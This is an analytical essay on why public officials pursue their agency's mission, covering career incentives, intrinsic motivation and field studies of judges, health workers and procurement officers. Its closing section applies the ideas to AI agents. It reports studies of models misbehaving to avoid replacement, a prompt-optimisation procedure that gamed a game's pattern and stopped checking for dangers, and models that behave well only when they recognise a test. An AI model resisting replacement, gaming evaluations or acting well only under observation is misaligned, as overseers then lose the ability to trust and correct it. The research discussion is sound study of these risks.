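Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because important cases attract more of them whatever the judge does. Only eight states provide separate evidence on the length of terms. In the two of those states where judges had to review every case, longer terms were followed by less research and fewer citations, perhaps because judges care less about work they can't choose.

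### What the official cares about instead

A small addition to Holmström's model shows why governors and judges can respond so differently. Suppose that the Justice Department lawyer also cares about winning for its own sake. Her effort then satisfies:

marginal cost of effort = career incentive + value she puts on the result itself

In the earlier example, the official's career incentive was 0.72 and her marginal cost equalled her effort. If she values each unit of performance at 0.5, her effort is 1.22 with a career at stake and 0.5 without one. If she doesn't value performance at all, losing the career incentive reduces her effort to zero. If her career had instead rewarded other activities, such as campaigning, losing it could lead her to do more of her real work.

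Politicians in their last term show several of these responses. According to research that Alt and colleagues review, members of the US Congress who are about to retire vote less often, and some studies find that they vote more sincerely when they do. In Brazil, mayors who can't run again are more corrupt than those who can. Without an election to win, some politicians seem to want more free time, others to follow their convictions, and others to make money.

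Among the state judges, the response depended on how they had won their posts. When states ended contested elections, the quality of judges' work rose where candidates had run without party labels but fell slightly where they had run for a party. In election years, both groups wrote fewer opinions, but only the quality of the party judges' opinions fell. Ash and MacLeod conclude that party elections tend to select people who care less about judging.

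In *Political Polarization and Judicial Selection*, Yu and Ash (2023) found that judges who joined courts through party elections wrote better decisions if they joined when voters were more polarized. Their explanation is that polarized voters choose by party whatever the candidates do, so candidates have less reason to campaign, and people who care about judging are more willing to run.

People with a job for life still care what others think. US federal courts publicly name judges with overdue matters, although a judge can't lose her post for being named. In *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, Petkun (2026) found that judges resolved the matters most exposed to this publicity about 14% faster than those least exposed. Higher courts were also more likely to reverse those decisions, and later delays cancelled some of the time saved. The effect was larger among younger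 judges, who may still hope for promotion to a higher court. The others may have hurried just to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues.

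## What else could give officials a sense of mission?

Intrinsic motivation means caring about the result of the work, apart from pay, promotion or reputation. It may be why some state judges did better work when they had less to fear from elections. It could also give an agency a mission even if nobody in it thought about a career. Foresters, for example, may concentrate on managing forests because people who love forests become foresters. The idea goes back at least to the sociologist Max Weber, who, according to *Bureaucracy and Development*, believed that officials serve the purpose of their office out of duty, in exchange for a secure post. In Holmström's model, by contrast, officials with a secure post and fixed pay would have no reason to work.

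### People who choose a mission they share

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employers and workers who care about what their organization does. All workers in the model are equally able, so none can build a reputation for talent.

Each worker carries out one project. It succeeds with a probability equal to her effort, e, and the burden of that effort is e²/2. If it succeeds, she receives a bonus, b, and a personal satisfaction worth v to her. She therefore chooses

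e = b + v

The employer gains R from a success but pays the bonus, b. A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the gain. The employer's expected gain is (R − b)(b + v), which is highest when b = (R − v)/2. If the worker values success more than the employer does (v > R), the best bonus is zero. The table assumes that R is 0.6 and that the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

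| Worker | Value she puts on success | Best bonus | Effort | Employer's gain | Effort with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Prefers a different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |

The worker who shares the mission works hardest and gets the smallest bonus. If she has a good offer elsewhere, the employer must pay her more, but still less than it would pay someone who didn't care about the work. The last column comes closest to describing a government that pays by grade. Without bonuses, she makes three times as much effort as the worker who prefers a different mission, compared with only 29% more when there are bonuses.

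Besley and Ghatak show that if people can move freely, workers end up with employers who share their mission, because a well-matched pair has more to gain from working together. They point out that nonprofit hospitals rely less on performance bonuses for managers than for-profit hospitals do, as their model predicts. Tirole's argument about goals that nobody can measure could also explain this.

A mission can also be hard to change when staff care about it. Suppose a new procedure would raise the employer's gain from success from 0.6 to 0.7, but the staff dislike it so much that the value they put on success falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The employer's expected gain would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this is why public agencies often seem to resist innovation. It could also explain some of the cases where officials refuse new tasks, which Tirole attributed to their doubts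 about their own talent.

An election can impose a new mission. If the staff then value success at 0.1 instead of 0.3 and the agency pays no bonuses, their effort falls by two-thirds. Besley and Ghatak write that morale can recover over time, as people who dislike the new mission leave and others join.

### When an agency should hire biased people

An agency may not want officials who share its aims exactly. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that officials who work because they care about the job should be biased. In some agencies they should favour clients more than the agency does, and in others they should be more hostile to clients. He finds that hostile officials produce more efficient results in a range of agencies.

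Bias can help an agency by making its officials work harder. Imagine an office that pays benefits unless its staff find proof of fraud. Suppose that an official's chance of detecting a fraud equals her effort, and that effort is as burdensome as in Besley and Ghatak's model. An official who values catching a fraud at 0.2 will catch 20% of them, while one who distrusts claimants and values it at 0.6 will catch 60%. In an office that refuses help unless its staff find evidence of need, a sympathetic official would look harder for the evidence. Hostility is useful only if the official needs proof to refuse a claim, since otherwise she could turn honest people away.

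Prendergast also concludes that people who choose their own jobs won't necessarily have the bias the agency needs. An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), predicts that recruits will tend to split into two groups. The benefits office might attract both people who want to help claimants and people who want to catch them cheating. Its staff could then all have a strong sense of mission but disagree about what the mission is.

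### What training and the daily task add

In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson argued that training, professional norms, colleagues and the situations officials face every day all shape what they pay attention to, so his explanation doesn't require officials to arrive with the right values. Examples include the prison officers who concentrate on control and the foresters whom Pinchot trained. A police officer called to a family quarrel has to calm everyone down before she can consider which law applies. After a few years of such calls, she may think of her job as keeping the peace, whatever she believed when she joined.

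Wilson also thought recruitment mattered, and Besley and Ghatak quote his advice that one way to change an organization is to have it recruit professionals whose values suit the change. The two accounts differ on what happens after people join. On Wilson's account, two recruits with the same values will come to care about different things if their agency sends one to a prison and the other to a probation office.

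An agency's wish to protect its collective reputation is a further possible source of mission.

### Health workers with almost no career

The best test of intrinsic motivation would study people who have no career at stake. Khan (2023), not the Khan who studied tax inspectors in Punjab, studied a group close to this in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*: 710 community health workers in the Pakistani district of Haripur. The workers, all women, visit households to give advice and basic care. They earn a fixed salary of about 17,500 rupees a month. They can apply to become supervisors, but there are few posts and outsiders compete for them. Managers don't monitor the visits, and by local accounts nobody leaves the job or loses it.

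Khan randomly assigned 267 workers to training about the mission. Once a month for three months, they met a facilitator, alone or in a group. They wrote down what they thought the mission was and watched a short video in which the district health officer described it as ensuring that no mother or child went without basic health services. They then discussed how this related to their own work and finished with a refresher course in basic skills. Another 89 workers could earn 25 rupees for each extra household they visited, up to 500 rupees a month (2.9% of their salary). A further 89 received both the training and the bonus, and 89 received neither. The rest took only the refresher course, which had no clear effect on visits.

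Each month, researchers asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area whether she had visited and what she had done. The table shows the increase for each group compared with workers who received nothing.

| Measure | No training or bonus | Mission training | Bonus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households visited in a month | 35.3% | +5.7 points | +9.7 points | +7.1 points |
| Visits to pregnant women that included a check-up | 35.9% | +6.0 points | +0.7 points | +5.6 points |
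| Visits that included screening for tuberculosis | 36.0% | +5.0 points | 0.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Vaccination camps organized in three months | 5.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The bonus increased visits more than the training did, but it made no clear difference to what workers did during them. The training also led workers to do more on each visit, and trained workers went to households farther from their own homes. Workers with both the training and the bonus made fewer visits than those with the bonus alone, apparently because they spent some time on tasks that earned them nothing.

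The bonus looks better if one counts everything the workers did. In the appendix to the version published in 2025, Khan reports an index of tasks that includes households nobody visited, and on this index the bonus group did more in total than the mission group because it made more visits. But the effect of the mission training lasted longer. In the month after the experiment ended, the share of households visited was still about 5 percentage points higher for trained workers than for the comparison group. The bonus group's lead had fallen to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

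Career concerns are an unlikely explanation for these results. The workers may have learned from the video what their boss wanted, but they could gain little by pleasing him, and those who took the training were no more likely than others to believe that someone was monitoring them. A career motive should also be weaker in people nearer the end of their careers, but there was no sign that the training had less effect on workers with longer service. The average worker had been in the job for 15 years.

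Khan attributes the improvement to stronger intrinsic motivation. Trained workers were more likely to say that the programme's mission was close to their own thinking, although people who have just attended three sessions on a mission may feel they ought to agree with it. The sessions may also have worked partly by giving the workers a clearer idea of what their job was, as Wilson would expect.

### The same officials under different presidents

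Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, tested whether officials do worse work when they disagree with the government they serve. They matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, which show many people's party. They then studied about 1.08 million contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose and monitor the government's suppliers.

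The study compares each officer's contracts under a president of her own party with those under a president of the other party. Her ability, training and profession stay the same, so they can't explain a difference. The average contract cost 18.6% more than its initial value. The overrun was about 1.1 percentage points smaller when the officer and the president belonged to the same party, a saving of $11,000 on a $1 million contract. The difference was 1.8 points for contracts of at least $25,000, which tend to need more judgment, and 0.4 points for smaller contracts, which could be due to chance. Delays on longer contracts were also shorter under a president of the officer's own party. The effect on costs was about the same when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama.

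Spenkuch and colleagues found no evidence for the most obvious career explanation, that superiors reward good work more when it comes from a political ally. Officers with smaller overruns were no more likely to be promoted, whichever party was in power. Belonging to the president's party had almost no effect on civil servants' pay, and procurement officers didn't receive easier contracts or fewer of them when their own party was in office. Private employers might still have treated officers differently, but it is hard to see why a company would give an officer more credit for a well-run contract just because her party had won the last election.

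Morale seems a better explanation, although the direct evidence for it is weaker. In a large government survey, employees reported making more effort and feeling more attached to their agency's mission when their party held the White House. The survey is anonymous and doesn't ask about party, so Spenkuch and colleagues had to estimate each person's likely party from their department, sex and minority status.

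These results support Besley and Ghatak's prediction that a new mission will hurt morale. They also suggest that staff turnover restores morale slowly, if at all. Political appointees changed with the president, but the mix of parties among career civil servants stayed almost the same. Officials who dislike a president's policies mostly stay, so the damage can last for the whole presidency.

The effect is small, about 6% of the average overrun. Party may be a poor measure of how officers feel about their mission, since an agency needs clean offices and working computers under any president. The effect might be larger among officials whose work changes more after an election, such as those who write environmental rules.

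### Does advertising a career attract the wrong people?

If a sense of mission comes from values, an agency that advertises good careers might attract people who care less about the work. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), using the Zambian government's drive to recruit community health workers in 48 districts, mentioned earlier. Posters in a random half of the districts promised "future career opportunities", such as becoming a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half emphasized helping family and neighbours.

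When the recruits arrived, those who had seen the career poster gave career opportunities 38% more weight among the benefits of the job than the others did. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. By the time they started work, the difference had disappeared. Any difference in their performance should therefore come from who had applied, rather than from what the government had promised them.

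Ashraf and colleagues explain why career prospects need not make an agency's recruits less devoted. Suppose the job is worth 5 to everyone, plus up to 5 more to people who enjoy helping their community. Someone whose next-best job is worth 10 will apply only if she is completely devoted. If career prospects add 2 to the value of the job, someone with an alternative worth 12 will apply, but only if she is just as devoted. The most able applicants are therefore equally devoted in both cases, and more able when the job offers career prospects. Career prospects also attract people with ordinary alternatives and little devotion, so the agency has to select carefully.

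The applicants broadly fitted this description. Those who had seen the career poster had higher exam scores on average but seemed slightly less devoted to their community. There was no difference in devotion among the top-ranked applicants, from whom selection panels mostly chose. The recruits from the career districts made more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

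This shows that an agency can use careers to recruit good staff without losing their devotion, but it doesn't show how much each motive affects their work. Among applicants who had seen the career poster, 25% hoped for a higher post in the health service, compared with 19% of the others. More ambitious people may work harder in response to the same prospects, so some of the extra visits could come from career concerns. But the prospects were distant, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 workers had applied for the training that leads to a higher post.

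### Telling the explanations apart

Any of these explanations can account for an official who works hard at her agency's main task. They differ on what would make her change:

| What changes | If careers explain the mission | If values explain it | If training and the daily task explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official nears retirement | She does less | Little change | Little change |
| Her superiors get a clearer view of one task | She usually does more of it | Little change | Little change |
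| Outside employers start to value that task | She does more of it | Little change | Little change |
| A new government changes the mission but not the rewards | Little change | She does more if she agrees with it and less if she doesn't | Gradual change as her training and daily work change |

The diplomats on Wilson's list take little interest in embassy security. In Tirole's explanation, the people who decide their future don't judge them on it. Besley and Ghatak would say that people join the diplomatic service because they care about negotiation. Wilson would add that diplomats train for negotiation and spend their days on it.

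If Tirole is right, diplomats about to retire should favour negotiation over security less strongly, because they no longer gain by impressing anyone with their negotiating. Diplomats who hope to work for security companies should neglect security less than those who hope to work for universities. Neither should be true if diplomats simply care more about negotiation than security. But people may hope to join a security company because they already care about security, so a sudden change in the companies' hiring would be a better test than comparing diplomats' plans.

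The State Department could run a cleaner test with the mock attacks suggested earlier. It would randomly assign embassies to two groups, showing the results only to the diplomats in the first group and to both the diplomats and the promotion board in the second. Diplomats who care about security but don't know where the weaknesses are should improve in both groups, while those who care mainly about promotion should improve much more in the second.

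If diplomats responded to an announcement that security is now part of their mission, it would be hard to tell whether they believed in it or expected promotion boards to start asking about it. Khan's training is better evidence because the workers had little chance of promotion. The trained workers did more tuberculosis screening and organized more vaccination camps, though the evidence for the camps is weaker. Neither task was among their core duties. Appealing to people's values can therefore reduce at least some neglect of secondary tasks.

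The same data also give some support to the career explanation. Workers who received neither the training nor the bonus screened for tuberculosis, a secondary task, on 36% of their visits, and gave check-ups, a core duty, on 36% of their visits to pregnant women. If careers are what make officials concentrate on a core mission, workers without careers should neglect both kinds of task to a similar degree, as these workers did. The comparison is rough, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in how often patients want them.

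### Are values a career choice too?

A defender of the career explanation could reply that people acquire their values partly for the sake of their careers. A student who would enjoy either forestry or surveying may choose forestry because it offers better jobs, and learn to care about what other foresters care about. A young prosecutor who hopes to join a law firm will find it easier to work late if she believes winning matters. By sixty she may believe it so firmly that she works as hard as ever in the month before she retires. Someone comparing older and younger prosecutors might then conclude that career concerns don't affect how hard they work, even though this prosecutor's career concerns shaped her values.

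This reply fits Dewatripont and colleagues' view that professions create a sense of mission, and leads to a prediction of its own. In the earlier case, Federal Trade Commission economists start to look for jobs at law firms instead of universities. If they work only to impress their next employer, those already at the commission should soon write more like lawyers. If they acquired their values as students who wanted academic jobs, they should carry on as before, and only economists who trained after the change should differ. If people become economists purely out of interest in the subject, the later recruits should not differ either. A test would have to follow several generations of recruits, which none of the three studies does.

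The reply works less well for the Pakistani health workers. They had spent an average of 15 years in a job that offered almost no promotion, and three short sessions still changed how they worked, which is hard to see as an investment in a career. The procurement officers are also hard to explain this way, because the quality of their work changed with the president while their profession and prospects stayed the same.

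If a defender of the theory insists that every value is a career decision, no evidence could count against the theory, which was Peirce's complaint about Downs. The narrower claim that careers influence which values people acquire is plausible. A forester who learned to care about forests to get a job may keep looking after them when she can no longer be promoted. Taking away the careers of today's officials might therefore change their behaviour much less than recruiting people who never expected a career.

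## Does an AI system have anything like a career?

Giving officials' work to AI systems would be a more extreme change than recruiting people who never expected a career. An AI system that read case files for the Justice Department and recommended which cases to bring would never become a partner at a law firm. But some AI systems now have public ratings, memories that last for months, or successors that may replace them, and any of these might make their present performance matter later.

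A system has career concerns in the sense of Holmström's model only if it meets five conditions:

- It has a lasting quality that others are unsure about, as they are about a lawyer's talent.
- Others can see its performance.
- Their beliefs about its quality decide some later reward.
- The agent that earns the reputation is the one that later gains or loses by it. This is identity continuity.
- The system acts on the prospect of the reward.

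Theories of human careers assume that the lawyer who wins a case in March is the same person who applies for a job in June. That assumption is not safe for software, which people can copy, reset, rename or replace. Software may also take no account of the future at all, whereas nearly all officials care about theirs to some degree, even if Tirole's conditions allow for those who care too little.

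| Condition | Translator with no memory | Agent with ratings | Model in training | Model facing replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lasting quality | Yes | Yes | Partly, since training changes it | Yes |
| Visible performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs decide a later reward | Not for the system | If ratings bring it work or money | Scores change the system itself | Continued operation |
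| Identity continuity | No | Only if it can't drop its name | Weak | Yes, until the replacement |
| Acts on the prospect | No | Depends on its design | Not necessarily | Sometimes, in simulations |

### A translator with no memory

An AI system might translate foreign documents for the department's lawyers. Its developer has finished training it, and it keeps no memory of earlier documents. The lawyers don't know exactly how good it is at legal German, but they can check its work and may switch to another product if it disappoints them. The system neither gains nor loses from that decision. Each translation starts afresh, so any benefit from the lawyers' good opinion would go to a later run rather than the one that earned it.

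In Holmström's formula, the system's discount factor would be zero. An official with a discount factor of zero and no other motive would do no work, because effort is a burden to her. The translation system still works because training has fixed how it responds to a document, and like a calculator, it needs no motive.

The hope that AI services could do without careers draws on an argument in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that highly intelligent systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that extend into the indefinite future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and more intelligence wouldn't give it one. On a task with a limited scope and a definite end, any effort the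 system puts into its own survival is wasted, and developers who want a fast, cheap service have a reason to eliminate that effort.

The same reasoning applies to careers, since promotion is also outside the task. Drexler lists continuous existence among the things that organisms need but AI systems can do without. He also writes that human life goals don't emerge directly from learning human skills. On this view, a system could learn to argue a case as well as a prosecutor does without acquiring any interest in the prosecutor's next job.

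This argument shows only that a capable system can lack a career, not that every system will. Drexler himself expected people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world. He also thought that competition among simple services might produce unintended strategic behaviour.

### An agent with a name and a record

Several products now resemble an employee more than the translator does. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives the example of Meta's Muse, a personal agent with its own email address and graded permissions to use other services. Such agents keep a memory and an identity from one task to the next. However, Su points out that no rule links their performance to later rewards. The user sets the permissions and pays for the subscription, but the agent itself gains or loses nothing by how well it works.

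*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a labour market that would supply this link. Clients don't know how capable an agent is or how much computing effort it puts into a job. They judge its ability by its past results, reviews and test scores, and offer more to agents with better records. The agent chooses its jobs and effort to maximize its profits over an endless future, with later profits discounted. It may accept low-paid work for the experience, as a young lawyer might.

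This is close to Holmström's model, which Zhang and colleagues cite, but the agents Zhang and colleagues describe can work on many jobs at once. A lawyer who neglects one of ten cases in a year damages a tenth of that year's record, while an agent that neglects one of 10,000 jobs would hardly affect its record. But copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a habit of neglecting a certain kind of job could affect thousands of results.

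Zhang and colleagues use the model to argue that agents will need to assess their own abilities and anticipate what others will do. The model assumes that an agent maximizes its discounted profits, so it isn't evidence that any real system does.

### When an agent can change its name

Even an agent that cares about future profits may not care about its reputation if it can easily get a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem, with ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the public blockchain Ethereum, as one example. The standard gives an AI agent an identity that clients can rate, but doesn't tie that identity to a known person or company. If clients stop trusting one identity, whoever controls the agent can create another.

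In the model, an agent's reputation consists of a score and a measure of how much evidence supports the score. An agent gets more business when its score is higher and when more evidence supports it. In each period the agent can work honestly and earn a fee, or it can take a large share of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation.

The table uses their baseline figures for the simplest case, in which a single job barely changes a reputation. The fee is 6% of the money the agent handles, and a dishonest agent can take 70%. Starting again under a new identity costs $50, and that identity attracts only $10 of business per period.

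| Money handled per period | Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.9 | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $600 | $655 |
| $300 | 0.95 | $360 | $171 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 | $1,200 | $661 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent stays honest while it is small and cheats once it handles more than about $446 per period. A better reputation increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal, and here the second increase is larger. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth more at either size, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. Gatta and colleagues note that the discount factor between jobs is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so a busy agent has more reason to protect its reputation.

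Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a dishonest agent to take a new identity generally deters cheating better than letting it keep its old identity with a worse score, although the rule might seem too lenient. Deterrence depends on how much of the reputation's value survives the misconduct, and an agent that keeps its identity after one terrible review also keeps most of its record, and so some of its business.

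A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can also help. Suppose the agent handling $1,000 must deposit $300, and tying up this money costs it $9 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is then worth $510 to the agent and cheating about $355. But the deposit makes honest business less profitable, so an honest agent puts less effort into the quality of its work.

These results come from mathematics and numerical solutions, without data from real agents. The model also leaves out differences in talent, one of the central elements of Holmström's model. Clients respond to an agent's score without inferring a lasting ability from it. This reverses the effect of experience. Holmström's lawyer works less as her record grows, but an honest agent in this model works at least as hard, because a good score attracts more business when more evidence supports it. The model is therefore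 closer to a theory of why shops protect their reputations than to a theory of careers.

It is also unclear whose behaviour the model describes. If a person controls the agent and keeps the money, that person has the incentive to cheat or stay honest, even if the software has no interest in its reputation.

### Identity continuity as a design choice

Su describes the discount factor as the share of an agent's future payoff that depends on its current identity surviving, and treats this share as something the agent's developer can choose. A longer memory, a permanent account and rewards for long service all raise it, while a reset lowers it to zero.

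The value of this share depends on how likely the identity is to survive and on whether the system gives any weight to future rewards. Suppose there is a 20% chance after each task that the owner will erase the agent's memory and record. If the agent would otherwise weight the next reward at 0.9, its effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it gives later rewards no weight, the factor is zero however long its memory lasts, so a lasting identity can strengthen an existing incentive to look ahead but can't create one.

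Su's main theorem concerns an agent that can work carefully or carelessly. Suppose that, after costs, careful work brings it an average of 1.5 per task and careless work brings 2.5. With no later tasks, it works carelessly. If carelessness would end all its later earnings, careful work is worth 1.5/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. This reaches 2.5 when δ is 0.4, so any agent with a higher discount factor works carefully. Better checks on its work or larger bonuses lower the threshold. An owner who can't check an agent's work well can therefore compensate by committing to keep the agent for longer.

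The theorem assumes that careless work always ends the relationship and careful work always preserves it. In Su's contract, however, the owner reacts to failures, which depend partly on luck. Suppose the owner detects half of all failures, and that careful work fails 10% of the time and careless work 50%. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, because careless agents sometimes escape punishment and careful ones are sometimes punished. Continuity still helps, as Su concludes, but an agent needs much more of it.

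Su also simulated agents carrying out thousands of tasks. Su programmed them to respond to future rewards, so the simulation can't show whether real agents would. Even with this programming, removing the rewards for long service changed the value produced per unit of cost by only 0.1%. Su's explanation is that bonuses and checks had already made careful work worthwhile.

Promotion had a much larger effect. Agents with good records could earn wider permissions, and when Su fixed all agents' permissions at a middle level, the value per unit of cost fell by 48%. Su attributes the fall to agents lacking the permissions needed for complex, valuable tasks. Promotion gives a human official both a reward and more power, but for these agents the added power alone explains most of the benefit.

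### Do AI models act on incentives?

Su then tested whether real language models respond to career prospects. In 240 runs, two models worked on 60 tasks such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. Half the runs included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. When a smaller model did all the work, the success rate was 90% without the message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A second set-up sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed a second attempt. Its success rate was 100% with or without the message.

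The message didn't make the models exaggerate their success either. But the test could detect little extra effort, because the smaller model already solved nearly everything except the scheduling tasks. The models also had no reason to believe the message, since nobody was going to pay them and they would keep no memory of the result.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested a simpler ability, whether models act on rewards a game assigns them. The experiment uses a different theory of Holmström's, about people who share the benefit of teamwork but bear the burden of their own effort. Reputation plays no part in the experiment.

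In the game, a model can earn a small reward by answering its own question, or it can give up points to discover a hidden danger that threatens a teammate. Suppose that answering its own question earns the model 0.35, while helping lowers its score by 0.10 and makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total. The team as a whole gains from the help. But if the model receives only 40% of the team's reward, it earns 0.30 by helping, which is less than 0.35. A model that maximizes its own score should help only if its share is above 45%.

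Three models switched close to the predicted point as Malenfant varied the costs and shares. The average error was 1.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 3.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, understood the rewards perfectly but helped in 98% of the cases where it would have scored more by not helping. Opus 4.8 also helped in 46% of such cases. In their stated reasons, the two models sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that preventing the teammate's unsafe choice was more important.

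Fable 5 didn't help consistently, though. In a version of the game where both players were models and neither's behaviour was fixed in advance, it helped in only 6% of cases when the cost was 0.15.

These results show that some models can follow a private incentive closely if someone states it in numbers, but a career requires more than that. The reward was immediate, the instructions described it exactly, and the model had no record to protect afterwards. A career depends on rewards that nobody has written down, so a system would have to work out for itself that looking able now might benefit it later.

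### What training rewards

While a model is in training, its evaluators' opinions affect its future, as a superior's opinion affects an official's career. The developer runs the model many times, scores its answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

Training resembles a career less than it seems to. Drexler notes that the "reward" in this kind of training is a signal that guides changes to the system, not something of value to it. Modern methods also pool the experience of many copies running at once, so no copy learns only from its own results. When a model scores well, training turns it into a slightly different model, rather than giving it anything like the better job that a prosecutor gets for winning a case.

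Training can nevertheless make a model behave like someone who wants to impress, even if no version of the model wants approval or expects anything from it. Suppose a model gives confident-sounding advice 10% of the time and plain advice otherwise. The confident advice is no better, but evaluators shown one answer of each kind prefer it 60% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of confident advice by 60/40, its share rises from 10% to about 87% after ten rounds.

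Malenfant gives an example of how this happens. An automatic procedure rewrote the models' instructions to raise their scores in the game. In each round, the model reviewed some of its past attempts and their scores, then proposed better instructions. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the model paid to look for the hidden danger fell from 51% to 0.3%.

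The new instructions had relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked most attractive was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. Like the teachers who drilled pupils for a test, the procedure had raised the score without doing the work that the score was supposed to measure. The procedure changed written instructions, not the model itself, but the selection worked in the same way.

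This resembles signal jamming in that measured performance overstates the quality the market wants to judge. But Holmström's market expects the lawyer to try to impress it and corrects for that, whereas evaluators who prefer confident advice may not know they have this preference, and so may not correct for it.

A model also keeps the habits it learned in training after the evaluators have gone, whereas the lawyer stops trying to impress when she is about to retire. An agency that used such a model would get the behaviour of an ambitious young official from a system with no career prospects.

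A developer can, however, remove the habit by rewarding something else. Malenfant designed a second procedure that compared pairs of cases that looked identical but had different hidden dangers, so a model couldn't score well by guessing from appearances. Under it, models kept looking for the danger whichever pattern the game followed. Changing what a human official cares about would probably take longer.

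### Imitating ambitious people

Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people with careers. A model may have learned from memos by officials who recommended the safe option to protect their reputations, or from letters by regulators who didn't want a company to complain. If the Justice Department asks the model for a memo on whether to bring a case, it may recommend caution because officials usually do in such memos.

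Drexler's point about life goals doesn't rule this out. A system can copy how ambitious people behave without sharing their goals, just as an actor can play a nervous job applicant without needing the job.

If a model is imitating human career concerns, its behaviour should depend on the role it is playing. The department could ask the same model to assess a set of risky cases, first as a lawyer hoping for promotion and then as one about to retire. If it recommended more of the risky cases in the second role, it would be reproducing the effects of human careers. A system with career concerns of its own would have no reason to change its advice between roles, since the role doesn't affect what happens to the system.

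The evidence for imitation is thin. Su cites earlier research in which emotional wording changed models' output. But a model imitating a worker whose job was at risk should have tried harder, or at least claimed more success, when Su told it that its employment depended on the result. It did neither, though the test was small and most tasks were too easy to reveal extra effort. Malenfant's results support selection by evaluators more strongly than this evidence supports imitation.

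### The threat of replacement

An AI model that may be replaced by a successor is the closest equivalent to an official who could lose her job. The developer is uncertain which model is better, so it tests both and keeps the better one. If the model responded as Holmström's lawyer does, it would work harder to look more capable than its successor. Su's message about continued employment was a weak version of this threat and produced no extra effort.

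Models have responded more strongly, and in a different way, in simulations with a more explicit threat. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) summarizes simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which leading models from several developers learned they were about to be replaced and misbehaved. According to the summary, misbehaviour was avoidable only when the model faced no threat and its goals didn't conflict with those it was supposed to serve. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the results may not apply to current ones.

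Rauba and colleagues see this as evidence that models can acquire goals of their own, such as survival. Alternatively, a model with a task to finish may resist replacement because it can't finish the task afterwards, which is the reasoning Drexler attributes to Bostrom. That explanation works less well if a threat can cause misbehaviour even without a conflict over goals. A model may also be imitating the many stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on. To tell a survival goal from imitation, researchers could compare a model facing its own replacement with the same model writing about another machine in that position.

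Misbehaving to avoid replacement is not signal jamming, whatever causes it. An official who works late to look more able is signal jamming, and her agency benefits from the extra work. If she instead hid a report recommending her dismissal, she would keep her job, but she would have done nothing useful for the agency and no one would learn anything about her talent.

Su warns that identity continuity could make this problem worse, because anything that makes continued operation more valuable to an agent also gives it more to lose from termination. In the earlier example, careful work brings the agent 1.5 per task. The whole relationship is worth 2.5 to it if its discount factor is 0.4, but 15 if its discount factor is 0.9. The more patient agent works more carefully, but it also has six times as much to protect. Su therefore recommends that owners give agents few permissions at first and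 keep resets easy. Easy resets reduce the agent's incentive to resist, but also its incentive to work carefully, which continuity was supposed to provide.

### Behaving well during tests

Developers judge models by testing them, so a model that can recognize a test could behave well only during tests. Su makes the same point about checks on an agent's work. If the agent can predict which tasks the owner will check, the checks prevent no more cheating than having no checks at all.

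Suppose a system gains 1 by cutting a corner when nobody is testing it and loses 9 if it does so in a test, perhaps because the developer withdraws the system. It should cut corners only when it thinks the chance of a test is below 10%. If 20% of its tasks are tests and it can't distinguish them from real work, it will never cut corners. If it can distinguish them perfectly, it will cut corners in all of its real work but never in a test, so its test record will be flawless in both cases.

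Human officials also behave differently when they can tell what is being monitored. The Chinese officials who reduced pollution upstream of monitoring stations, but not immediately downstream, knew exactly where the government was measuring it. They were acting to protect their career prospects, while a model might behave differently in tests for another reason. Evaluators can only reward good behaviour that they see. If tests differ consistently from real work, training may produce good behaviour only in tests, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

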